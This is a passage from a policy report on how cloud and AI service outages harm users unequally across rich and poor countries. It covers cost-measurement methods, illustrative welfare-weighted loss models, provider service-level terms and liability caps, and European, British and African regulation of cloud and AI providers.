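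The withdrawal lasted about 19 days, or roughly 450 hours. That is about 18 times as long as the Claude chatbot was unavailable in the 90 days up to 10 June, a bad period for it. But the order did not cover Anthropic's less advanced models, so most customers could presumably use those instead. Their loss was the difference between the best model and the next best, plus the work of switching and testing again.

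It is unclear who outside the US lost most, but it was probably software companies, researchers and security teams that had just built their work around the two strongest models. Clinics and aid agencies in poor countries were probably less affected, because they tend to choose cheaper models and change them less often. AI Consult, for example, ran on GPT-4o, which was about a year old when Korom and colleagues published their results. Translating a leaflet or checking a malaria prescription doesn't usually require the most capable model.

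A broader government order, barring a provider from serving a particular country, could do far more harm because customers there would lose all of the provider's models, including the old and cheap ones. A second American provider would be a good backup during a data centre fault but not during such an order, since the same government could stop both. Customers also couldn't predict when service would return. The median outage lasts about an hour, so a clinic can sensibly wait for it to end, but an order may last for a day or for years, and the provider's engineers can't end it.

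## How to measure the harm and compare populations

A missed diagnosis, a crate of spoiled tomatoes and a family's missed meals have no common unit, so most published estimates of outage costs count what is easier to measure, usually lost output, companies' losses or users' complaints. All three measures give most weight to rich countries, which makes them a poor guide to where people suffer most.

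### What the usual figures count

NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* is a website where anyone can get a rough estimate of what an internet shutdown costs a country. (NetBlocks is a group that monitors internet disruptions.) One of the tool's methods comes from a 2016 report by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. According to Advocacy Assembly's *Unveiling the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*, it starts from a country's GDP and considers how long the cut lasted and how many people it affected. In simplified form:

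Cost = output per hour × hours lost × share of output that depends on the internet

The first term alone creates a large gap between countries. *Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters* (Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues, 2025) gives yearly output per person, adjusted for prices, as $52,589 in the UK and $2,791 in Uganda. If an outage stopped all economic activity for a day, the formula would put the loss at $144 per person in the UK and less than $8 in Uganda. The third term usually widens the gap, because more of a rich country's output depends on the internet.

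For sub-Saharan Africa, NetBlocks also offers a specialised model by the African research group CIPESA, so the choice of model can affect a comparison between an African country and another one. NetBlocks built the tool to discourage governments from ordering shutdowns, and a rough national total is enough for that purpose. When the tool launched, a director of the Internet Society said that it helps to quantify the economic cost but that the harm to people can't be quantified. The Internet Society (2025) has since published its own calculator, but it also estimates economic effects.

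Complaint counts, such as Ookla's, favour countries where people know the reporting website and still have a connection.

Insurers count companies' losses. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed Windows computers around the world, grounding planes and closing businesses (Gorelick, 2024). *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (Parametrix, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the cost. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such failures, counted only losses at the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, so its estimate leaves out the losses of, for example, a Kenyan clinic whose computers crashed.

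The estimate also covers only direct losses, which the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* defines as lost revenue and extra expenses. If an American hospital postponed an operation, the estimate includes the hospital's lost fee but not the patient's extra week of pain. Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10–20% of the total, so counting only insured losses would leave out most of the cost even to these companies.

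Parametrix looked at how much each industry relied on the failed software. The six airlines on the list lost about $860 million, or 1.7 days' revenue. The 130 manufacturers together lost $36 million, less than six minutes' revenue, mainly because the failure affected few of them.

Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, give a more general formula for a firm's loss. If a backup starts before the cloud service returns, the loss is

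L = a × [U + b(T − U) + bV/2]

Here a is the loss per day without a backup, T is the length of the outage, U is the time until the backup starts, b is the share of the loss that remains while the backup is running, and V is the time the firm needs to return to normal after the service is restored. Without a backup, the total loss is a × (T + V/2). V is halved because the daily loss falls steadily to zero during the recovery.

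For example, suppose an outage stops a firm's business for three days and the firm recovers steadily over the next two. Without a backup, it loses four days' worth of business (3 + 1). If a backup starts after one day and cuts later losses to 40% of what they would have been, the firm loses 2.2 days' worth (1 + 0.8 + 0.4).

Lopez and Nkameni multiply each firm's loss by its turnover. They cite a rule of thumb from the insurance market Lloyd's that one day of interruption costs 1/365 of a year's turnover. By that rule, a supermarket chain with a turnover of $3.65 billion loses $22 million in this outage if it has the backup, and a market trader with a turnover of $3,650 and no backup loses $40. An insurer needs to know about the $22 million because it may have to pay it. But the chain's customers can shop elsewhere, while the trader may have to borrow to buy food.

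The formula also doesn't match how losses grow over time for many households. A firm's loss starts at once and slows when its backup takes over, while a household with some cash and food loses little at first and much more once those run out.

### Giving more weight to a poor person's dollar

The World Bank has developed a measure for natural disasters that accounts for who bears the loss. *Unbreakable* (Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues, 2017) compares two flood defences that cost the same. One would prevent $10 million of damage a year in a wealthy district, and the other would prevent $5 million in a poor one. A traditional analysis ranks the first higher, even though the second may do more for people's well-being.

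To compare such losses, economists use a function that describes how well-being rises with consumption. Hallegatte and colleagues use a standard one in which each extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has more. It implies that a small loss should have the weight

Weight per dollar = (average consumption ÷ own consumption)^η

The exponent η (eta) sets how quickly the value of a dollar falls as people get richer. Hallegatte and colleagues use 1.5. A dollar lost by someone who consumes a quarter of the average then counts as 4^1.5 = 8 dollars, and one lost by someone who consumes four times the average counts as an eighth of a dollar. If η is 1, the first loss counts as 4 dollars and the second as a quarter of a dollar. If η is 0, every dollar counts the same.

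The choice of η is partly a moral judgement, as Hallegatte and colleagues acknowledge, so no experiment can settle it. The usual cost figures are implicitly based on an η of 0, which is also a judgement. It implies that losing $5 matters equally to a banker and a refugee, which few people would accept.

The measure also gives extra weight to concentrated losses. With η at 1.5, one person who lives on $4 a day and loses $3 suffers more than twice as much harm as three people on the same income who lose $1 each, combined. This matters for outages, where many users lose a few minutes and a few lose a week's income.

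Hallegatte and colleagues applied the method to the July 2005 floods in Mumbai, which destroyed 35 billion rupees of assets. Poor households were 71% more likely than average to be flooded, and they lost more relative to their wealth. The loss of well-being was equivalent to a fall in consumption of about 60 billion rupees shared across the whole city. They call the ratio of the asset loss to the well-being loss socioeconomic resilience, and it was 57% for Mumbai.

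The method can also estimate the value of help that doesn't prevent damage. Hallegatte and colleagues estimate that doubling support for Mumbai's households after the flood, or doubling the diversity of their incomes, would each have reduced the loss of well-being by about 9–10%. In a cloud outage, the equivalent would be a cash reserve at an aid office, which would reduce the harm without shortening the outage.

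Later estimates show a larger gap between monetary losses and well-being losses. Middelanis and colleagues found that each dollar of disaster damage reduces well-being as much as an evenly shared $2 fall in a country's consumption. The poorest fifth of people in each country bear 9% of the damage but 33% of the well-being loss. Middelanis, Jafino and Kawasoe (2026), in *Coverage or Intensity of Support?*, start from lost consumption instead of damaged assets and estimate the world's yearly loss at $758 billion, equivalent to $1,143 billion in well-being.

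These studies compare people with the average in their own country. Uganda's resilience of 24% means that a dollar of damage there is as bad as a $4 loss shared by all Ugandans. In the UK, where resilience is 50%, the equivalent is a $2 loss shared by all Britons. We can't use these numbers to compare a Ugandan with a Briton, because that requires the same reference level of consumption for both.

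### Four people in the same outage

No standard measure of outage harm combines dependence, buffers, substitutes and income. The model below is a simple illustration with invented numbers:

Loss = dependence × time beyond the buffer × share without a substitute × welfare weight

The first three terms give the number of days' consumption that a person loses. The welfare weight converts these into days of consumption for someone who lives on $20 a day. With η at 1.5, a dollar lost by a person living on c dollars a day has the weight (20/c)^1.5. But a day's consumption costs a poor person fewer dollars, so the weight for a whole day is lower:

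Weight per day = (c/20) × (20/c)^1.5 = (20/c)^0.5

In this example, each person loses the digital payment service they normally use.

| Person | Dependence | Buffer | Share without a substitute | Consumption a day | Weight per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London employee | 0.9 | 2 days | 0.05 | $80 | 0.5 |
| Nairobi trader | 0.6 | None | 0.5 | $5 | 2 |
| Member of a displaced Sudanese household | 0.8 | 1 day | 0.9 | $1.25 | 4 |
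| Migrant worker in Dubai | 0.7 | 2 days | 0.3 | $20 | 1 |

The trader starts losing sales immediately, so she has no buffer. In a four-day outage, her loss is 0.6 × 4 × 0.5 × 2 = 2.4.

| Person | Weighted loss, 3 hours | Weighted loss, 4 days | Loss in plain dollars, 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| London employee | 0 | 0.05 | $7.20 |
| Nairobi trader | 0.08 | 2.4 | $6.00 |
| Member of a displaced Sudanese household | 0 | 8.6 | $2.70 |
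| Migrant worker in Dubai | 0 | 0.4 | $8.40 |

After three hours, only the trader has lost anything. The displaced household's loss per person passes hers after about 30 hours and is 3.6 times hers after four days. In plain dollars, though, the displaced household loses the least of the four and the Dubai worker loses the most.

The choice of η matters less than one might expect. The displaced household comes first in the four-day outage for any value above about 0.6. Other assumptions can change the order more easily:

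- If the displaced household has already run out of food when the outage starts, its loss after three hours is 0.36, nearly five times the trader's.
- If the aid agency can pay 80% of the transfer in banknotes, the household's four-day loss falls from 8.6 to 1.9, below the trader's.
- If the Dubai worker's family lives on $5 a day, has no savings and can't receive money any other way, the loss is 5.6 when calculated for the family. That puts it second.

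The order can also change if harm is added up across each group. A four-day outage that affected 50,000 displaced people and 5 million London employees would cause a total loss of about 430,000 for the displaced people and 225,000 for the employees. With 10 million employees, the totals would be roughly equal, although each employee's loss would still be small.

The model treats the fourth day without money as no worse than the second, although hunger gets worse with time. It also leaves out the backlog after a repair, which kept the displaced family in the opening example waiting for three days. Both omissions make the family's loss look too small. The trader's loss looks too large because the model treats lost sales as permanent, although some customers will buy more the next day.

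### How countries compare

Comparing countries requires data on how much people depend on digital services and what they can fall back on. The table combines figures on mobile money and cables from earlier sections with estimates of output and resilience from Middelanis and colleagues. The last column shows the share of submarine cable pairs on a major route that land within 25 km of each other. Dashes mark missing data.

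| Country | Output per person | Resilience to natural disasters | Use of mobile money | Cable pairs that land close together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | $2,791 | 24% | Only formal savings for 40% of adults | 71%, through neighbouring countries |
| Tanzania | $3,621 | 24% | Used by 64% of rural households | 71% |
| Kenya | $5,683 | 34% | Only formal savings for 34% of adults | 71% |
| Cameroon | $4,871 | 26% | – | 57% |
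| Sudan | $2,469 | 36%, partly imputed | – | – |
| United Arab Emirates | – | – | – | 100% |
| United Kingdom | $52,589 | 50% | Rare | 31% |
| Australia | $60,409 | 52% | Rare | – |
| Sweden | $62,665 | 70% | Rare | – |

The resilience scores describe how well people cope when a disaster destroys assets, which an outage normally doesn't do. They are still relevant because they include household savings from the World Bank's Findex survey, income from outside the household's own work, and support after a disaster. A separate column for access to emergency funds would partly count these resources twice.

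The scores may be too favourable for mobile money users, though. Middelanis and colleagues found that richer countries are more resilient partly because more of their people have access to financial services. Having savings in an account helps people after a flood, but not if the account is with the mobile money service that has failed.

Some of the scores are also hard to believe. Sudan, which is at war, scores slightly higher than Kenya. Four of the inputs for Sudan are estimates based on other countries. Tajikistan, with an output per person of only $4,472, has the highest score of all 132 countries, just ahead of Norway. Middelanis and colleagues had to estimate Tajikistan's figure for income from welfare and other transfers.

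The Internet Society's resilience index covers the internet connection itself, combining measures of infrastructure, performance, security and market conditions. Vajjala's *Why AI Requires a Resilient Internet* compares the index with survey data on AI use, and describes the Netherlands and Denmark as having top-tier connectivity and the US as having only average scores. Those scores date from 2023, before the cable failures in West and East Africa in 2024. A country can also score well overall while one of its provinces depends on a single cable.

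Uganda and Tanzania do badly on every measure in the table. Both have had internet shutdowns of four or five days since October 2025. Those most at risk are probably households that have no bank account and use mobile money, along with the agents and small traders who earn their living through it. The northern Ugandan villages where few people own a phone are poorer but less exposed.

Displaced people in Sudan, many of whom depend on aid, would probably be harmed even more, but no one has the data to confirm it. Families of migrant workers in the Gulf could also be badly exposed, especially if they live on each month's transfer, but this is a guess because there are no figures on delayed remittances.

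The data gaps are largest where the danger seems greatest. Afghanistan, South Sudan and Yemen have no resilience score. Surveys record whether people have savings but rarely whether they could access them when the phone network is down. Cloud companies know which customers a fault affected, and mobile money operators know how many payments failed, but neither normally publishes these records by district. A phone survey of a few thousand households in the week after a large outage would fill much of the gap at little cost.

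### Whether rich, digital societies are more exposed

One could argue that these failures do more harm in highly digital countries than in less digital ones. In the Nordic countries, people pay for nearly everything by card or phone, and in Sweden only about one shop purchase in ten is in cash. Most Swedes also use one electronic identity, BankID, to log in to their banks and to public services. If BankID failed, having a second bank account might not help much. A Ugandan farmer can go back to cash within days, whereas a Swedish supermarket may have no staff who remember how to work without its computers.

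In July 2021, a cyberattack on a software supplier disabled the tills at Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain. Coop closed most of its roughly 800 shops, some for days, so even customers with cash couldn't shop there. But other supermarkets stayed open, so most people could buy food nearby.

The model partly supports the worry. Suppose the London employee moves to Stockholm and, in a four-day outage, has no food at home, no cash and no other shop or payment service. With η at 1.5, her loss is 1.8, still below the trader's 2.4 and the displaced household's 8.6. But if η is below about 1.1, her loss is the largest. The rival view is therefore right if rich people have no slack and we give the poor only modest priority.

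The first condition seems unlikely to hold for most Nordic households. Three days' food at home would cut her loss by three-quarters. Most people have some food at home, and shops, banks and the state can extend credit to customers with steady incomes. Sweden, Denmark and Norway have resilience scores of 70–76%, among the highest in the world. The condition could hold if a failure lasted weeks and took down every payment method, because everyone's buffers eventually run out.

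Averages can also hide people in rich countries who have little to fall back on. Someone in London with one prepaid card, an empty fridge and no relatives nearby resembles the Nairobi trader more than the employee.

The failure at Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, is stronger evidence for the rival view. On 18 September 2025, a botched firewall update stopped many customers from reaching Triple Zero, the national emergency number. The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* reports that the failure lasted more than 14 hours and potentially affected 605 calls, of which 455 seem not to have connected. Optus has linked it to two deaths, which coroners are still investigating. (Early reports mentioned four deaths, according to Information Age.)

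Optus customers were rich by world standards and lived in a country with several mobile networks. RNZ reports that most ordinary calls got through by another route, but emergency calls failed. When a phone can't use its own network, it should "camp on" to a competitor's to make an emergency call. Many phones didn't, and TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, says the independent review left the reason unresolved. One possibility is that their own network still appeared to be working, so they didn't search for another.

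A person whose heart has stopped has a buffer of a few minutes, whatever their income. Savings and a full fridge can't extend it, so any substitute for the failed service has to work at once. Australia had another failure in July 2026, when a nationwide outage at Telstra, the country's largest phone company, affected more than 600 emergency calls (Telecompaper's *Telstra faces multiple investigations after nationwide outage*).

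All the cost measures handle a failed emergency call badly. Such a call costs a phone company almost no revenue and barely reduces output. The well-being measure is little better, since Hallegatte and colleagues left deaths out of their estimate for the Mumbai flood. Weighting deaths by income would also be wrong, because it would make an Australian's life count for less than a Ugandan's. It seems better to report deaths separately than to combine them with lost income in one total.

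Rich countries can be as exposed as poor ones to the loss of emergency calls, or more exposed where the poor country has no working ambulance service to call. This isn't true of payments, where savings and second accounts make a large difference. A poor country can also lose emergency calls and payments at once, as Afghanistan did in its 2025 blackout.

### When dependence grows faster than slack

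If both extremes have some protection, risk may peak somewhere between them. In another invented example, a country moves from cash to mobile payments in three stages:

| Stage | Dependence | Share without a substitute | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people pay by phone | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Most pay by phone, and cash is scarce | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Nearly all pay digitally and have several ways to do so | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

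An outage of a given length does the most harm in the middle stage. This peak disappears if the third stage never arrives, because harm then keeps rising as cash declines. It also disappears if people keep their cash and second accounts when they start to pay by phone.

There is good reason to expect a dangerous middle stage, because a payment app can spread across a country in a few years, while slack takes longer to build. Middelanis and colleagues found that higher-income countries are more resilient because of things that tend to go with income, such as formal jobs, access to financial services and broad welfare programmes, rather than because of income itself. Apart from financial access, these usually take decades to develop. In Uganda, for example, many adults already rely on mobile money for their savings, but few have a pension or unemployment insurance.

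AI may be following a similar path. Vajjala found that the countries where more people get news from chatbots don't consistently have the most resilient internet, and that the countries with the highest risk of a shutdown seem to be among the heaviest users. But the survey covers few countries and only the use of AI for news, which people can also get from the radio. Most poor countries still depend too little on AI to be near a peak.

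The strongest objection is that mobile money itself gives households slack against other dangers. Kenyan users of M-PESA seem to have avoided a 7% fall in spending after a shock, which would come to nearly 13 days' spending if it lasted six months. The invented trader in Nairobi loses 1.2 days' spending in a four-day outage. On these rough numbers, a household that has one bad shock a year would still gain from the service even if it failed for four days every couple of months. This does not hold if an outage coincides with the shock, because that is when the household needs the service most.

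If outage risk peaks in the middle stage of adoption, people at that stage have more to gain from a cash reserve or a second network than people at either end. They are not necessarily worse off than before they adopted the service. The evidence for such a peak is mostly indirect, because no study has measured household losses from the same outage in countries at different stages. The AWS failure of October 2025, which reached users in both Nigeria and Britain on a Monday morning, would have been a good opportunity for such a study.

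## What laws and contracts require of cloud and AI providers

A Nairobi trader who loses sales in a cloud outage normally has no contract with the cloud company, so she can't bring a contract claim against it. Her payment company has one, but it usually offers little more than a discount on later bills. European law gives regulators some power over the providers themselves, while African rules mostly bind the local bank or payment company.

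### What the contracts promise

A service-level agreement is the part of a contract in which the provider promises a level of availability and states what the customer gets if the provider misses it. In a 30-day month, 99.99% availability allows about four minutes of downtime, 99.9% allows 43 minutes and 99.5% allows 3.6 hours.

| Service | Availability promised | Who gets the promise |
|---|---|---|
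| AWS virtual machines in two or more zones | 99.99% | All customers |
| A single AWS virtual machine | 99.5% | All customers |
| Google Cloud virtual machines in two or more zones | 99.99% | All customers |
| Azure OpenAI (OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud) | 99.9% | Paying customers |
| OpenAI API, Scale Tier | 99.9% | Enterprise customers that pay in advance |
| OpenAI API, pay as you go | None in the standard terms | – |
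| Anthropic API, Priority Tier | 99.5%, as a target | Customers with an existing commitment |
| Anthropic API, standard tier | None ("best-effort") | – |

The AWS figures come from AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* and the Azure figure from the consultancy Redress Compliance. Most people and firms that use an AI model directly from its developer have no such promise. According to Anthropic's *Service tiers*, the company no longer sells Priority Tier, which doesn't cover its newest models. Uptime Institute reports that the Claude API's availability over 90 days in early 2026 was about 99.05%, below the 99.5% target.

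OpenAI does sell a promise, but it is expensive for a small organisation. *Scale Tier for API Customers* lists prices from about $2,500 for the minimum 30 days to $22,500 for GPT-5.5. The smallest purchase for GPT-4o, the model behind the Kenyan clinics' AI Consult, costs about $4,900.

Customers can recover little of the loss an outage causes. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business can't claim lost profits, and its other claims can't exceed the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. A firm that spends $200 a month on Claude could recover at most $2,400. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 has similar limits, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The big cloud companies' standard terms also cap claims at 12 months' fees. For ordinary ChatGPT users, the cap is the higher of $100 or a year's payments, according to the terms that ConductAtlas tracks.

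Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension of service. It may suspend a customer if, for example, the law prohibits the service or one of Anthropic's suppliers cuts it off. These grounds presumably cover government orders like the one of June 2026. Anthropic may also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

### The credit for a ten-hour outage

A hypothetical payment company in Accra spends $3,000 a month on AWS machines in two zones of one region. It handles 50,000 payments a day and earns $0.08 on each, or $4,000 a day. One weekday, all its machines lose their connection for ten hours, during which it would normally handle 70% of the day's payments.

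- Availability for the month: (720 − 10) ÷ 720 hours ≈ 98.6%
- Credit: 30% of the bill, because availability was between 95% and 99%, or $900
- Lost fees: 35,000 payments × $0.08 = $2,800

The credit covers about a third of the lost fees, or more if some customers pay later. But it depends on the bill, not the loss. A company with the same customers but more efficient software might spend only $500 a month on machines, and it would get $150. Customers get nothing from AWS, although they couldn't make $280,000 of payments through the company that day, if the average payment is $8.

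The company gets the $900 only if it files a claim within about two months and sends logs that prove the outage. It can't take the money as cash, since AWS normally deducts it from later bills for the same service. Redress Compliance reports that most claims for Azure OpenAI fail because customers haven't collected the necessary records.

AWS's 99.99% promise also defines an outage narrowly, as a time when all of a customer's machines in two or more zones have no outside connection. In the October 2025 outage, machines that were already running kept running, so many customers probably had no claim under that promise. They could claim for DynamoDB, the database that failed. The whole event lasted over 14 hours, but DynamoDB was unreachable for 172 minutes, which put its availability for the month at 99.6%. AWS pays 10% of the database bill at that level, so a company with a $500 bill would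 get $50.

AWS customers get no credit for outages caused by cable breaks, because the agreement excludes internet problems outside AWS's network. It also excludes causes beyond AWS's reasonable control, which presumably include the drone strikes in the Gulf.

Nkolwoudou Afane (2026), in *Quand le cloud s'arrête, le contrat doit prendre le relais*, argues that a promise of 99.9% availability only partly addresses what happens when a service fails. He suggests that contracts might also cover how the service runs in a reduced form and how it recovers. Redress Compliance advises large buyers to negotiate stronger terms privately, but a payment company that spends $3,000 a month has little chance of getting them.

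### The European rules that reach providers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. They must test their systems, report major incidents and plan how to leave any technology supplier that supports a critical function. Their contracts for these functions must set precise performance targets.

DORA also lets three EU financial authorities name critical technology providers and supervise them directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities started with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. The 19 companies they chose include AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). Eurofi's *Cyber and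 digital operational resilience* (2026) reports that this oversight began in full in January 2026.

Each provider has a lead overseer that can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If the provider refuses to cooperate, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for every day of delay, for up to six months. A company with a turnover of $365 billion a year could be fined up to $10 million a day, or about $1.8 billion over six months.

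But the fines are for refusing information, inspections or progress reports. A provider that rejects a recommendation has to explain why. National authorities can then, as a last resort, order banks to stop using that provider. The authorities would probably hesitate, since moving a bank to another cloud can take years and may itself cause outages.

*Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over American companies. By law, EU overseers can inspect a site outside the EU only if the provider consents and the host country doesn't object. Those conditions would apply in Virginia, where AWS runs some of its most important control planes.

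Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury chooses the companies, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervise them together. The UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists the first four: Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle. Oversight of them began on 13 July 2026. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added five in November and expects the total to remain small.

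These companies must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. Tech Monitor reports that they must test their resilience and assess themselves regularly. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that they must keep regulators and the firms that rely on them informed in a major incident. These duties cover only the services they provide to British finance.

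NIS2, an EU directive on cyber security, covers many organisations besides financial firms, including cloud companies, data centres, content delivery networks and DNS providers. They must have backups and disaster recovery plans, and manage the risks from their suppliers. After a significant incident, they must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within about a month.

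A complete outage of a cloud service counts as significant if it lasts more than 30 minutes. A partial outage counts if it lasts more than an hour and affects 5% of the service's EU users or a million of them, whichever is fewer. A partial outage that affected ten million people in Africa and nobody in the EU wouldn't meet this test, though it might count for another reason, such as a large financial loss to the provider.

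| | DORA | British regime | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | 19 by name | Nine by name | Most large and medium-sized ones, and DNS providers of any size |
| Supervisor | One of three EU financial authorities | Three British financial regulators | Usually the EU country where the company has its main European base |
| Strongest penalties | Daily fines; banks may have to stop using the provider | Public censure; limits or a ban on supplying financial firms | Maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
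| Dedicated AI developers | None | None | No separate category |

### Whether any rule keeps an AI model available

Neither financial regime yet covers OpenAI or Anthropic in its own right, but this may change in the EU. At a Paris conference on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but he gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) gives a similar account of the officials' signals.

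Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that a parliamentary committee published a report on AI in financial services in January 2026, six months before Britain designated its first critical third parties. All nine companies designated so far supply cloud services, financial software or market data.

Some AI services may already be covered because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds. If a bank uses an OpenAI model through Azure for a critical function, the overseers can presumably examine Microsoft's part of the service, but it is less clear what they could ask of OpenAI. NIS2 may also apply to some AI companies, since its definition of cloud computing includes some software that customers use online. A model offered through an API could arguably qualify.

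For now, EU supervisors place most of the responsibility on banks. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) explains that the supervisors' 2026 statement on technology risks from the most advanced AI models creates no new legal duties for the companies that provide the models. The European Central Bank recommends that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud companies and prepare fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

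DORA's contract rules may push AI developers to commit to performance targets. A bank needs such targets in its contract before it can use a model for a critical function, and a best-effort API has none. The bank must negotiate its own terms, buy the model through a cloud company that offers a target, or use it only for non-critical work.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a backup, but doesn't make one compulsory. It sets stricter rules for high-risk AI systems, which include those that decide who gets public benefits and those that sort emergency calls. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

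Article 15 also sets no minimum availability. Software that was down all day might well comply if it clearly alerted an emergency operator that it had stopped and passed each call to a person. The Act requires that someone be able to step in when a high-risk system needs human oversight, but it doesn't require enough staff to do all the work by hand. The hypothetical welfare office that kept four of its 20 people could have met the oversight rule and still left 800 callers without help.

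The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since changed the timetable through a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026). The European Commission's first proposal would have delayed many of these rules until as late as December 2027.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also reduce serious risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents. An outage that led to a death might count as such an incident. But the Act doesn't require general-purpose models to stay available, and neither do DORA, NIS2 or the British regime.

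### African rules on outsourcing

African central banks regulate the use of outside suppliers mainly through the banks and payment companies they license. Kenya has an outsourcing guideline for banks. Nigeria and Ghana cover suppliers in their cyber security rules for financial firms. The West African monetary union, whose eight countries share a central bank, covers them in its rules on banks' internal controls. In general, a bank that outsources a service stays responsible for it, must check the supplier beforehand and must plan for its failure.

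According to Tanzania Daily News, the Bank of Tanzania oversees third-party technology providers, but it is unclear whether this includes foreign cloud companies. Tanzanians made 7.96 billion mobile payments in 2025, or about 22 million a day, so the central bank has good reason to want power over those companies. No African central bank appears to have named a foreign cloud company as critical and begun to inspect it.

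If AWS fails and takes down a payment company in Accra, Ghana's central bank can penalise the company or order it to get a better backup, but it can't make AWS change its software. The payment company pays for the backup and will probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

Market size explains much of the difference. European banks need certain clauses in their cloud contracts, such as a right to audit the supplier, and the big cloud companies offer these as standard additions because so many customers ask for them. Africa accounts for only about 0.3% of the world's public cloud use, so a single African regulator that threatened to order its banks off AWS would put little of Amazon's revenue at risk, and the order might harm the banks more than Amazon. The monetary union is in a slightly better position because it can make one demand for eight countries.

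Contract disputes are also harder to pursue from Africa. A Kenyan business with a claim against Anthropic must take it to an arbitrator in San Francisco under California law, whereas a French one goes to Dublin under Irish law. Neither can join a class action. Because liability is capped at a year's fees, the flight and the lawyer could easily cost the Kenyan business more than it could win.

A clinic may be in an even weaker position. According to OpenAI's *Service terms*, the company doesn't intend its services to be used to diagnose or treat illness. AI Consult was a joint project with OpenAI and may have its own agreement, but a clinic that built a similar tool on the standard API would struggle to argue that OpenAI owed the clinic's patients a working service.

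Rules on local companies can still help a lot, because much downtime has local causes. In the earlier invented example of a city with few network routes, a cloud region that never failed would have prevented only about four of the 80 hours of downtime a customer had each year. A central bank can require a mobile money company to keep a second site, tell customers quickly about a failure and make sure its agents have enough cash. Even in the EU, third parties caused only about a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual DORA report, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

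### Whether European rules help users elsewhere

European oversight could help users elsewhere because providers run much of the same software for everyone. If a British regulator persuaded AWS to remove a dependence on its Virginia data centres, a bank in Lagos would benefit as much as one in London. Better testing of Microsoft's software updates would also protect email in Cape Town. Regulators have reason to ask for such changes because faults in Virginia can disrupt European banks.

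Other improvements would benefit only Europe. A spare data centre in Frankfurt doesn't help a payment company whose systems are in Cape Town, and a right to audit covers only the bank whose contract includes it. The companies Britain has designated include Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, whose name refers to Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A payment company in Accra may well have its contract with that company, but the British rules don't entitle it to the updates a London bank gets during an incident.

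African regulators also lack a formal way to learn what European regulators find. Business Quarter reports that EU and British authorities signed a memorandum in January 2026 on cooperation over critical providers, but it covers only those two parties. A central bank in Nairobi or Abuja could ask for a similar agreement, which would cost little and might reveal weaknesses in services its own banks use, although confidentiality rules could limit what the European authorities share.

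European rules could make service worse for customers they don't protect when capacity is short. Suppose an AI provider gets 100 requests and can answer only 80. If it treats them all alike, each has an 80% chance of an answer. If 40 come from European banks with guaranteed service, the provider answers all of those and only 40 of the other 60, so the chance for everyone else falls to 67%. Providers already sell this kind of priority, and a legal duty towards some customers would have the same effect unless providers also added capacity.

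It is too early to know how much these requirements matter in practice. The failure of Microsoft's services for almost 24 hours in November 2026 is a poor test, although the company was under both DORA and British oversight at the time. The defect dated from July, the month British oversight began, and regulators can't be expected to find every bug in a supplier's software. A better test would be whether providers' later failures become shorter or rarer, in their African and Asian regions as well as their European ones.

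## What AI providers could do, and whether they owe it

No European or British rule requires AI companies to keep a general-purpose model available, but they already take some precautions for commercial reasons and could add several more cheaply. What they owe a clinic in Nairobi depends partly on which failures each precaution can prevent, since a second data centre in Oregon, for example, would not help if the clinic's internet line were down.

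### Running a model in several regions

A provider can keep copies of a model in several cloud regions and send each request to one with available chips. If a region fails, the others take over. This is easier for a model than for a mobile money ledger, whose copies must all show the same balances.

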